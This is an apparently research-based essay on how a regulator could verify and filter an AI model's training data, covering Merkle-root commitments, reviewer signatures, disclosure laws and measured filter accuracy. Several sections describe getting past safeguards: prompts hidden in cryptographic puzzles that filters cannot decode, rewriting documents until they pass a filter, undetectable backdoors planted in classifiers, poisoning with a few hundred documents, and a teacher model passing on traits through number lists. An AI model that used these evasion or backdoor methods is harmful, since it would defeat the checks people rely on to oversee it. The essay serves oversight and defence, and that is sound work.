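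A filter that runs much faster than the chatbot doesn't have time to solve the puzzle, and without the solution the numbers look random. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that their chatbot's behavior may be contrived, since they built it to decode such prompts. But they argue that attacks that first looked artificial have often become real, and cite the 2016 theft of over $60 million from a system on the Ethereum blockchain.

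Ball and colleagues' theorem on outputs allows the filter to run for longer than the model, but it assumes a "harmfulness oracle", a standard of harm that neither the model nor the filter has access to. In the proof, an output counts as harmful if it hides a message behind a puzzle that would take any efficient filter too long to solve. This shows that a standard of harm can be impossible to check efficiently, but not that the hazards of biology texts are this hard to check. They also point out that where harm is easy to recognise, an output filter is trivial to build.

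None of these theorems concerns filtering a training corpus, and only part of the reasoning applies to it. A laboratory could use the same technique to hide encrypted recipes in ordinary-looking documents, and neither a filter nor a biologist would notice. But ordinary training would not decode the recipes, because the word choices that encode them appear random without the key. The model would learn only the surface meaning of the documents. It might memorise a document and repeat it to someone who holds the key, but a laboratory would have easier ways to pass on a recipe.

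A prompt filter also has to answer while the user waits, and the theorem depends on the filter being much faster than the chatbot. A laboratory, by contrast, can spend months reviewing its corpus and can use a filter larger than the model it plans to train. The cryptographic results are therefore a good reason to distrust claims that a filter catches everything, but they don't show that careful review of a corpus must fail.

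### Consulting a judge about secret data

If biologists must supply the verdicts, the regulator might ask them to judge documents that it never sees itself. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) studies checks of this sort, in which a computation uses answers from an outside source that no program can replace. Cryptographers call such a source an oracle. The paper's examples include a doctor who decides from confidential medical records whether an employee is fit to work at heights, and a laboratory that tests a secret drug molecule.

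The claim has the form:

> There is a secret w such that D^f(x, w) = 1.

Here x is public, f is the oracle, and D is a program that queries f and then accepts or rejects. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no zero-knowledge method works for every such program, even if the person checking is allowed far more time than the program takes.

The drug example shows why. A company claims to know a molecule that passes every test. If no such molecule exists, a cheating company can pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed, and otherwise follow the honest procedure. A partner who never asks the testing laboratory about that molecule sees exactly what an honest company would have shown, and accepts the false claim. To catch the cheat, the partner must ask about the molecule, which requires knowing its secret structure.

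The proof treats the test results as independent random bits and shows that some checks, though not necessarily all, cannot stay secret. Chiesa and colleagues extend it to debate, a method in which a second AI system challenges the first one's claims. An honest challenger can make checking faster but doesn't restore secrecy.

The way out is for the oracle to sign its answers. A digital signature is a short string that only the holder of a secret key can produce for a given message, and that anyone can check with the matching public key. To a question q, the oracle returns its answer a with a signature σ on both:

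> f̂(q) = (a, σ), where σ = Sign(sk, (q, a))

The prover collects the signed answers and then proves in zero knowledge that every signature is valid and that D accepts when given these answers. The verifier never has to query the oracle. This works for every such program if collision-resistant hash functions exist.

For a secret corpus, w would be the documents, x would include the root r, and the oracle would be a panel of biologists who answer "hazardous" or "not hazardous". The regulator would learn nothing about the text except that the panel had cleared every document under r. The panel would see every document it judged. Chiesa and colleagues say that the signer must keep its key and the questions private and sign only correct answers. Their proof establishes that the answers carry valid signatures, but the regulator has to trust that the signer gave the right answers.

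The impossibility result applies only when the data must stay secret from whoever checks the claim. A regulator allowed to read the corpus can hash the documents, compare the result with r, and ask the biologists its own questions, though the biologists may still be wrong.

### The approval signature

A laboratory doesn't need a signed answer for every document. Reviewers can sign the Merkle root once, together with a statement of what they did:

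> σ = Sign(sk, (r, N, hash of the criteria, scope of the review, date))

An approval signature is a signature on the root, r. Signatures are commonly 64 bytes long, so signing 500 million documents separately would take 32 gigabytes, while signing the root takes only 64 bytes. A signature on r also covers one particular collection. With separate signatures, a laboratory could assemble individually approved documents into a collection that nobody had considered as a whole.

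The cryptography from earlier in the chain then carries the verdict to the model. The signature ties the reviewers' statement to r. Inclusion proofs tie the training examples to r, and evidence of exclusivity ties the final weights W* to those examples. The regulator can conclude:

> Every document that influenced W* belonged to a corpus that these reviewers approved, under these criteria, on this date.

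This sentence describes what people decided, not whether they decided correctly, and it is as reliable as the chain behind it. The conclusion also holds if the laboratory trains on only some of the approved documents, since leaving documents out creates no new combinations. Some other kinds of approval would not hold for a subset. For example, if reviewers had certified that the corpus was politically balanced, a laboratory could still train on documents from only one side, and its training data would be unbalanced.

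A valid signature shows that someone used a particular key. The regulator needs separate evidence that the key belongs to a qualified biologist, that nobody has stolen it, and that the biologist doesn't depend on the laboratory for a salary. The regulator could keep its own public list of reviewers' keys and require, say, three signatures from a panel of five, so that one bribed or careless reviewer could not approve a corpus alone.

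The reviewers' signed statement should include a hash of the written criteria, so that the laboratory cannot later claim they applied a stricter standard. It should also state how much they read, because a signature on r alone does not show whether they read every document or only those a filter flagged. A document of 1,000 tokens takes about three minutes to read, so reading all 500 million documents would take 25 million hours, or nearly 14,000 people working for a year. If a filter picked out 1 per cent for human review, the work would still take about 140 people a year. In practice, the reviewers would be approving a procedure in which a program cleared most of the documents and people read the rest.

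The reviewers' signature doesn't cover a new version of the corpus, because removing even one document changes r. The laboratory can limit the extra work by giving each shard its own root and having reviewers sign those as well as r. If it then changes one of 5,000 shards, the reviewers need to reread at most 100,000 documents. Alternatively, the laboratory can prove that the new corpus is the old one minus a list of deletions. New documents need more thought, because each might combine with something the reviewers approved earlier.

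Reviewers may need to withdraw an approval because they discover a mistake or because new research makes an approved text dangerous. The old signature will still pass the mathematical check, so they have to announce the withdrawal somewhere the regulator will look, such as a public append-only log. The log entry would give r, the reason and the date, and anyone relying on an approval would have to check the log first. Withdrawal doesn't remove what a model has already learned from its weights, but the regulator can identify the affected models because each run's records point to the root it used. The regulator could then ask for retraining or for limits on who may use those models.

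Reviewers will sometimes be wrong, and the regulator can estimate how often they miss hazardous texts by mixing known examples into what they read. If they miss 10 out of 200, their estimated miss rate is 5 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 2 to 9 per cent. The estimate applies only to hazards like the ones in the test, and the laboratory must remove the test documents before it computes r. Adding a second reviewer reduces misses, but two biologists with the same training and criteria tend to overlook the same things. If each misses 10 per cent of hazardous documents, together they will probably miss more than the 1 per cent expected if their errors were independent.

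When someone finds an error, the signature shows who approved what and under which rules. Neither the laboratory nor the reviewers can change that record, so both have a reason to be careful.

### What disclosure laws require

Current transparency laws require much less than a signed root. Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. Under the European Commission's template, providers list the main public datasets, disclose their use of licensed, user and synthetic data, and name the web domains that supplied the most text, which for large companies means the top 10 per cent of domains by the amount of content taken. They also describe in general terms how they removed illegal content.

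Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers who offer generative AI systems to the public in the state to post a high-level summary of their datasets on their websites. The summary must include the sources or owners of the datasets, the approximate number of data points, and the dates of collection. Developers must also state whether the data include copyrighted material, personal information or synthetic text, and whether they cleaned or modified the data.

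The European summary gives more detail about websites, and the Californian one covers ownership and personal information more directly. Neither law requires the developer to commit to its corpus, to let anyone check the summary against a training run, or to have an outside expert review the documents for hazards. The hypothetical laboratory could leave 50 hazardous papers among its 500 million documents without changing a word of either summary.

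## How accurate data filters are, and what passes a correct one

Nobody can prove that a filter flags every hazardous document, so the regulator has to rely on measurements of how often it fails. Researchers run the filter on documents that already have labels and calculate two numbers:

> recall = hazardous documents flagged ÷ all hazardous documents
>
> precision = hazardous documents flagged ÷ all documents flagged

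Suppose 10 of 1,000 test documents are hazardous, and a filter flags 16 documents, 8 of them hazardous. Its recall is 80 per cent and its precision is 50 per cent. Many papers combine the two in an F1 score, which is twice their product divided by their sum, or 0.62 here. Low recall leaves hazardous text in the corpus, while low precision means the laboratory loses useful text. An F1 score doesn't show which of the two is low.

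Researchers can also train one model on filtered text and another on unfiltered text, then compare what the models learned. This takes far more computing power, but it comes closer to what the regulator wants to find out.

### The Deep Ignorance filter

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually detailed public test of a biology filter. The researchers trained on about 410 million web documents, then on 89 million documents with more scientific and instructional text, for a total just under the hypothetical laboratory's 500 million.

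The researchers did not try to identify genuinely dangerous text. They used a harmless proxy: the knowledge covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test that experts wrote about biology related to weapons. The test's creators also supplied 24,453 scientific papers that contain such knowledge and 66,360 papers on general biology. The filter works in three steps:

1. Before filtering, the language model Llama 3.3 70B extracts unusual scientific terms from 15,231 of the proxy papers and checks that each is relevant to biological risk. The researchers keep a term only if proxy papers account for at least 40 per cent of its occurrences. This leaves 6,178 terms.
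2. A simple program searches every document for these terms. If it finds fewer than two, the document stays in the corpus.
3. A small classifier reads the remaining documents in chunks and gives each chunk a score from 0 to 1. If any chunk scores above 0.0105, the filter removes the document.

The classifier needed labelled examples from outside scientific journals, because the same knowledge can appear in a lecture or an exam. The researchers had a language model rewrite papers in forms like these. They also had Llama 3.3 70B label about 75,000 web documents that the keyword list had flagged. So many of the 198,184 training labels depend on a language model's judgement as well as the experts'.

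The keyword list alone had a recall of 98.0 per cent and a precision of 58.3 per cent on the papers and their rewritten versions. When the researchers added web documents, recall was 98.2 per cent and precision fell to 44.0 per cent. The test papers came from the same collection as the papers that supplied the terms, so recall could be lower on other kinds of text. The training corpus was in English, and the figures don't cover translations. Adding the classifier keeps many harmless documents that the list alone would remove, but it also lets more proxy documents through.

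O'Brien and colleagues compared several combinations of the keyword list and the classifier. Their strong filter removed every document that the keyword list caught, 8.42 per cent of the main collection and 9.36 per cent of the final one. Their weak filter did the same to the main collection but used the classifier on the final one, removing 4.96 per cent of it. Even running the classifier on both collections added only 0.83 per cent to the training computation. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a summary from the research group that led the project, notes that the main filtering run needed no large language model.

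### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and tested them in two ways. In the multiple-choice test, the prompt included all four answers. In the other test, the prompt included only the question, and the researchers calculated the probability the model assigned to each answer. Guessing would score 25 per cent on either test.

| Filter | Proxy biology, multiple choice | Proxy biology, answers scored separately | General knowledge |
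|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 44.9% |
| Strong | 35.4% | 24.4% | 43.2% |
| Weak | 34.0% | 26.8% | 44.8% |
| Keywords and classifier throughout | 35.3% | 25.7% | 43.9% |

Filtering brought scores down to about chance when the models could not compare the answer options. With multiple choice, the filtered models still scored 9 to 10 points above chance. They may have kept some biology knowledge or used clues in the wording. On the original version of WMDP-Bio, always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent. The researchers had already removed 405 questions that three other models could answer from the options alone, but some clues may have remained.

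Another experiment gives reason to be cautious about these scores. O'Brien and colleagues trained some models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting this to suppress the proxy knowledge further, but the models' scores on proxy biology often rose. The researchers suspect that the false documents made the models more familiar with biological language and so better at exploiting clues in the questions.

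They also tested whether someone could restore the missing knowledge by training a filtered model further. This matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and change. They trained on the proxy papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. An earlier version of the paper, *Deep Ignorance* (2025), reports that each attack took about 17 hours on two accelerators.

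O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, and that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think good data may be harder to get than computing time, since WMDP's creators reported spending over $200,000 on their datasets and tests. This difficulty would slow an outsider who downloads the model, but not a laboratory that already has hazardous papers. To guard against such a laboratory, the regulator needs evidence that no undeclared training took place.

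Filtering may also work better for facts than for behaviour. In other studies, removing toxic text sometimes made safety-trained models easier to manipulate with certain prompts. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small part of the training data, whereas a model can produce toxic language without them. Their result is therefore weak evidence that removing violent text would make a model peaceful.

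### A classifier that did well only on test data

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter that Anthropic built for text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The researchers had no labelled documents, so they generated some by having one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer harmless science questions and another, trained only to be helpful, answer questions from the WMDP benchmark.

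On these artificial documents, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with written instructions was the best classifier, with an F1 score of 0.96. A much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task scored 0.94. Running Claude on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they used the small model and tried adding Claude as a second check. With that check, filtering slightly raised the weapons-question score of the model trained on the filtered data, instead of lowering it.

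Chen and colleagues suggest that real training documents differ from generated ones, so a regulator that measured recall on generated examples could choose the worse of two filters. Their result is a useful warning because nobody was trying to fool the filter.

The small classifier alone lowered accuracy on the weapons questions from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, with an error of 0.4 points on each figure. Chance was again 25 per cent, so the filter removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

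> (33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 33%

Scores on harmless tasks did not fall significantly. By the same calculation, O'Brien and colleagues' weak filter removed 50 per cent of the advantage on multiple choice and 84 per cent when the researchers scored each answer separately. The models and questions differed, so these figures don't show which filter was better.

Chen and colleagues also read samples that their filter had flagged and found that these matched the harmful information they wanted to remove. This is evidence of good precision but not evidence about recall, because the samples did not include hazardous documents that the filter missed.

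Companies have published less about the filters they use for released models. According to Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), OpenAI said it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of an open-weight model. Stella Biderman, a researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, told the magazine that companies keep such details secret for competitive reasons and out of concern over copyright. O'Brien and colleagues likewise found that developers who mentioned filtering did not say precisely what they removed or how they measured success. A regulator therefore has no published error rate for these filters.

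### Filtering single tokens

A document filter must keep or remove a whole document, even if only one paragraph is hazardous. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) tests a filter that removes individual tokens. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for hazardous content and tried to preserve general biology.

The researchers labelled tokens with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into features that people can often describe. They collected 600 features related to medicine and labelled a token "medical" if it strongly activated at least two. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, to cover whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". They trained a 224-million-parameter classifier on these labels and used it to scan the training data.

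They compared two treatments of the flagged tokens. Loss masking lets the model read the tokens but keeps it from learning to predict them. Removal also replaces each token with a placeholder, so the model never reads it.

Rathi and Radford measured how much computation the filter wasted from the point of view of someone who wanted a medical model. If C is the computation used to train the filtered model, and C₀ is the computation an unfiltered model needs to predict medical text equally well, then:

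> slowdown = C ÷ C₀

In the largest models tested (1.8 billion parameters), token removal gave a slowdown of more than 7,000, meaning that an unfiltered model could match the filtered one's medical predictions with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. Document filtering gave a slowdown of about 30. Both effects grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams. They did slightly worse in biology, but showed no noticeable loss on subjects far from medicine.

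The document classifier had a higher F1 score than the token classifier (0.94 against 0.89), but its filter was less effective. The scores measure different things, since one is computed over documents and the other over tokens. A document classifier can correctly label an article "not medical" even if it contains a medical sentence, and that sentence then stays in the training data. A model can learn from such fragments. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from short passages in otherwise English documents.

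The researchers also flipped some labels at random to test the effect of labeling errors. When errors were rare, even a small increase made the filter much less effective. Lowering the classifier's threshold could compensate for a poor classifier, but it removed more useful text, so recovering the lost general ability required a larger training run.

If the hypothetical laboratory filtered tokens, the hazardous words would still be in the documents under r, so the claim that C contains no hazardous text would be false. The laboratory would instead have to make the claim about the training sequences and their masks, and commit to both. With loss masking, the regulator would also have to accept that the model reads the hazardous words as context.

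The experiments used models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, with medicine as a substitute for weapons knowledge. Rathi and Radford warn that the benefit could shrink in much larger models, which may learn dangerous skills from the few samples that get through the filter. In describing GRAM, an experimental way to control access to dangerous capabilities, Anthropic adds that some of these capabilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

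### What a good filter leaves behind

The figures below are illustrative, since nobody knows how many hazardous documents a typical corpus contains. Suppose that 1 in 10,000 of the laboratory's 500 million documents is hazardous, and that its filter has a recall of 95 per cent:

> 500,000,000 ÷ 10,000 = 50,000 hazardous documents
>
> 50,000 × 0.95 = 47,500 removed
>
> 50,000 − 47,500 = 2,500 remaining

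If the filter also wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless documents, it removes about 5 million of them, and fewer than 1 in 100 of all the documents it removes are hazardous. Precision is much higher on a typical test set because hazardous examples are common there. More than a third of the documents used to test O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list contained proxy knowledge. If that list caught 8.42 per cent of the laboratory's corpus, including 49,000 of the 50,000 hazardous documents, only about 1 in 860 of those it caught would be hazardous.

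The regulator could ask biologists to read a random sample of what remains. Suppose they read 3,000 documents and find nothing hazardous. If p is the hazardous share of the corpus, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

> (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 ÷ 3,000 = 0.1%

For this corpus, the bound is 500,000 documents, ten times the number assumed to be there before filtering. Even if the laboratory had never run the filter, the biologists would have had a 74 per cent chance of finding nothing, so a clean sample of this size is almost no evidence that the filter worked.

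To bound the number of hazardous documents below 100, the biologists would have to read about 15 million documents and find none:

> 3 ÷ (100 ÷ 500,000,000) = 15,000,000

At three minutes per document, this would take about 420 people one year. The bound also assumes that their labels are perfect. Missing a random 5 per cent of hazardous documents would raise it only from 100 to about 105, but if they consistently missed one kind of hazard, even reading the whole corpus would give no bound on that kind.

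Reviewers could save time by focusing on documents that scored just below the filter's threshold, where mistakes are probably more common. This would help them improve the filter, but they would still need a very large sample from the rest of the corpus to bound the number of hazardous documents with very low scores.

The harm that 2,500 missed documents could do may depend on what they contain. Researchers have planted a backdoor with only 250 poisoned documents, but those all taught the same behaviour. Missed documents spread across unrelated subjects might teach a model very little, while a few that explain one crucial step could matter a great deal.

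### When the developer knows the filter

A recall of 95 per cent is an average over the documents in a test:

> recall = Pr[F(d) = 1], where d is a hazardous document drawn at random from the test set

A developer who wants to keep a hazardous document in the training data can rewrite it until a version passes the filter. The filter's recall on documents selected this way is zero, however high its recall on the test set.

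The measured rate affects only how many versions of a text the developer has to try before one passes. If each version independently had a 5 per cent chance of passing, 45 versions would give a 90 per cent chance that at least one did. Real versions of a text resemble each other, so this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a filter with an acceptable rate of ordinary errors can be nearly useless against deliberate attempts to get past it.

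The regulator can hire people to search for texts that get past the filter, but a failed search does not prove that none exist. *Deep Ignorance* similarly notes that its attacks on finished models give only a lower bound on how badly a safeguard can fail.

If the developer also trained the filter, it could have planted a backdoor that makes the filter pass any document carrying a secret signal. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) proves that such a backdoor can be impossible to detect under standard cryptographic assumptions.

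One of their results concerns a tester who can run the classifier but not look inside it. The maker can add a backdoor to any classifier by using a digital signature as the signal. The classifier behaves normally unless part of the input is a valid signature. The tester would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the altered classifier differs from the original, so measured recall would be the same for both. Someone who could read the program might notice the part that checks signatures.

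Another result holds even when the tester can see everything, including the weights and the training data. It applies to particular learning methods that first compute random features of each input and then learn from those features. The dishonest trainer uses the prescribed method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. No efficient test can then distinguish the backdoored classifier from one trained honestly.

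Goldwasser and colleagues describe this second result as a proof of concept, and it does not show that someone can hide a backdoor equally well in every text classifier. But it means that publishing a filter's weights and training data may not be enough to show that the filter has no backdoor. The regulator could train the filter itself, or supply the random numbers used in training after the laboratory has committed to the training data and method. A proof that the laboratory ran the filter on every document would not rule out a backdoor, because a backdoored filter can be run correctly.

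### Hazardous information in the prompt

Even if the filter makes no mistakes and the corpus contains no hazardous documents, the trained model could still help with a hazardous task if someone gives it the missing information.

O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions based on the summaries of proxy papers. The closed-book version gave the model only the question, and the open-book version added the summary containing the answer. The filtered models did well on the open-book test, because filtering had removed facts about biology but not the ability to find an answer in a supplied text. A model that can search the web could find such a summary without the user's help.

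The researchers then added circuit breaking, extra training that disrupts the model's internal processing when a forbidden subject comes up. Filtered models with this safeguard resisted the open-book questions. But none of the models resisted an attacker who trained them further and then supplied the summary.

*Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* says that filtering alone is not enough to make open-weight models safe. O'Brien worries that companies treat it as a robust solution, and he expects aggressive filtering to work for a time but become less effective as models improve. A regulator who has established exactly what a model was trained on would therefore still need to ask which tools and documents users can give the model.

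### Traits in unrelated data

A model can also acquire a trait that no document in its training data appears to contain. Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the design, in which researchers tell a teacher model that it is obsessed with cats and ask it to continue lists of numbers, such as 845, 778, 982. They then fine-tune a student model on the teacher's numbers. The training data contains no reference to cats, but the student sometimes names the cat as its favourite animal and answers in the style of a cat lover.

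Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a smaller open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Schrodi and colleagues later showed it in Gemma 3 4B. A filter that passes the lists of numbers is correct, since nobody could learn about cats by reading them. If a teacher had a more worrying trait, such as a tendency to deceive, biologists and classifiers could correctly clear every document it wrote, and the student might still acquire the trait.

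This may not happen in every training run. Cloud and colleagues did not see the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a form of low-rank fine-tuning. If that is right, full training on a large corpus might not show the effect. The explanation is hard to check for the GPT models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works. The examples also concern preferences and styles of behaviour, which are much simpler to pass on than the details of a laboratory procedure.

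The hypothetical laboratory can reduce the risk by recording which model wrote each synthetic document and avoiding text from models closely related to the one it is training. The regulator could then ask about the behaviour of the models that wrote the documents as well as the documents themselves.

### Facts inferred from scattered hints

Individually harmless training documents can together reveal a withheld fact. Suppose a laboratory removes every document that identifies a city, but leaves three that refer to it by a code name. One places it about 340 kilometres from London, another about 880 kilometres from Berlin, and the third about 1,050 kilometres from Madrid. Anyone with a map can work out from these distances that the city is Paris.

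Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could do this during training. They fine-tuned models on distances between known cities and a city identified only by a code name. When later asked about the code name, without the distances in the prompt, a model could identify the city as Paris and answer other questions about it. The model had combined hints from separate training examples. They also found that this ability was unreliable, especially when smaller models had to learn complicated patterns.

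Token filtering has a related weakness. Rathi and Radford note that a model trained with loss masking may form an idea of the forbidden words from the text around them, because it still reads those words as context. Replacing the words with a placeholder avoids this but leaves gaps in the sentences. A placeholder would not have hidden Paris either, since none of the hints contains the city's name.

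The city experiment was easier than inferring a dangerous procedure would be, because every hint concerned the same unknown, the distances determined the answer, and the models already knew a lot about Paris. A laboratory procedure may depend on many details that a model cannot work out from harmless text. The regulator can test for particular withheld facts by questioning the finished model, but a wrong answer may mean only that the model failed to make the inference that time.
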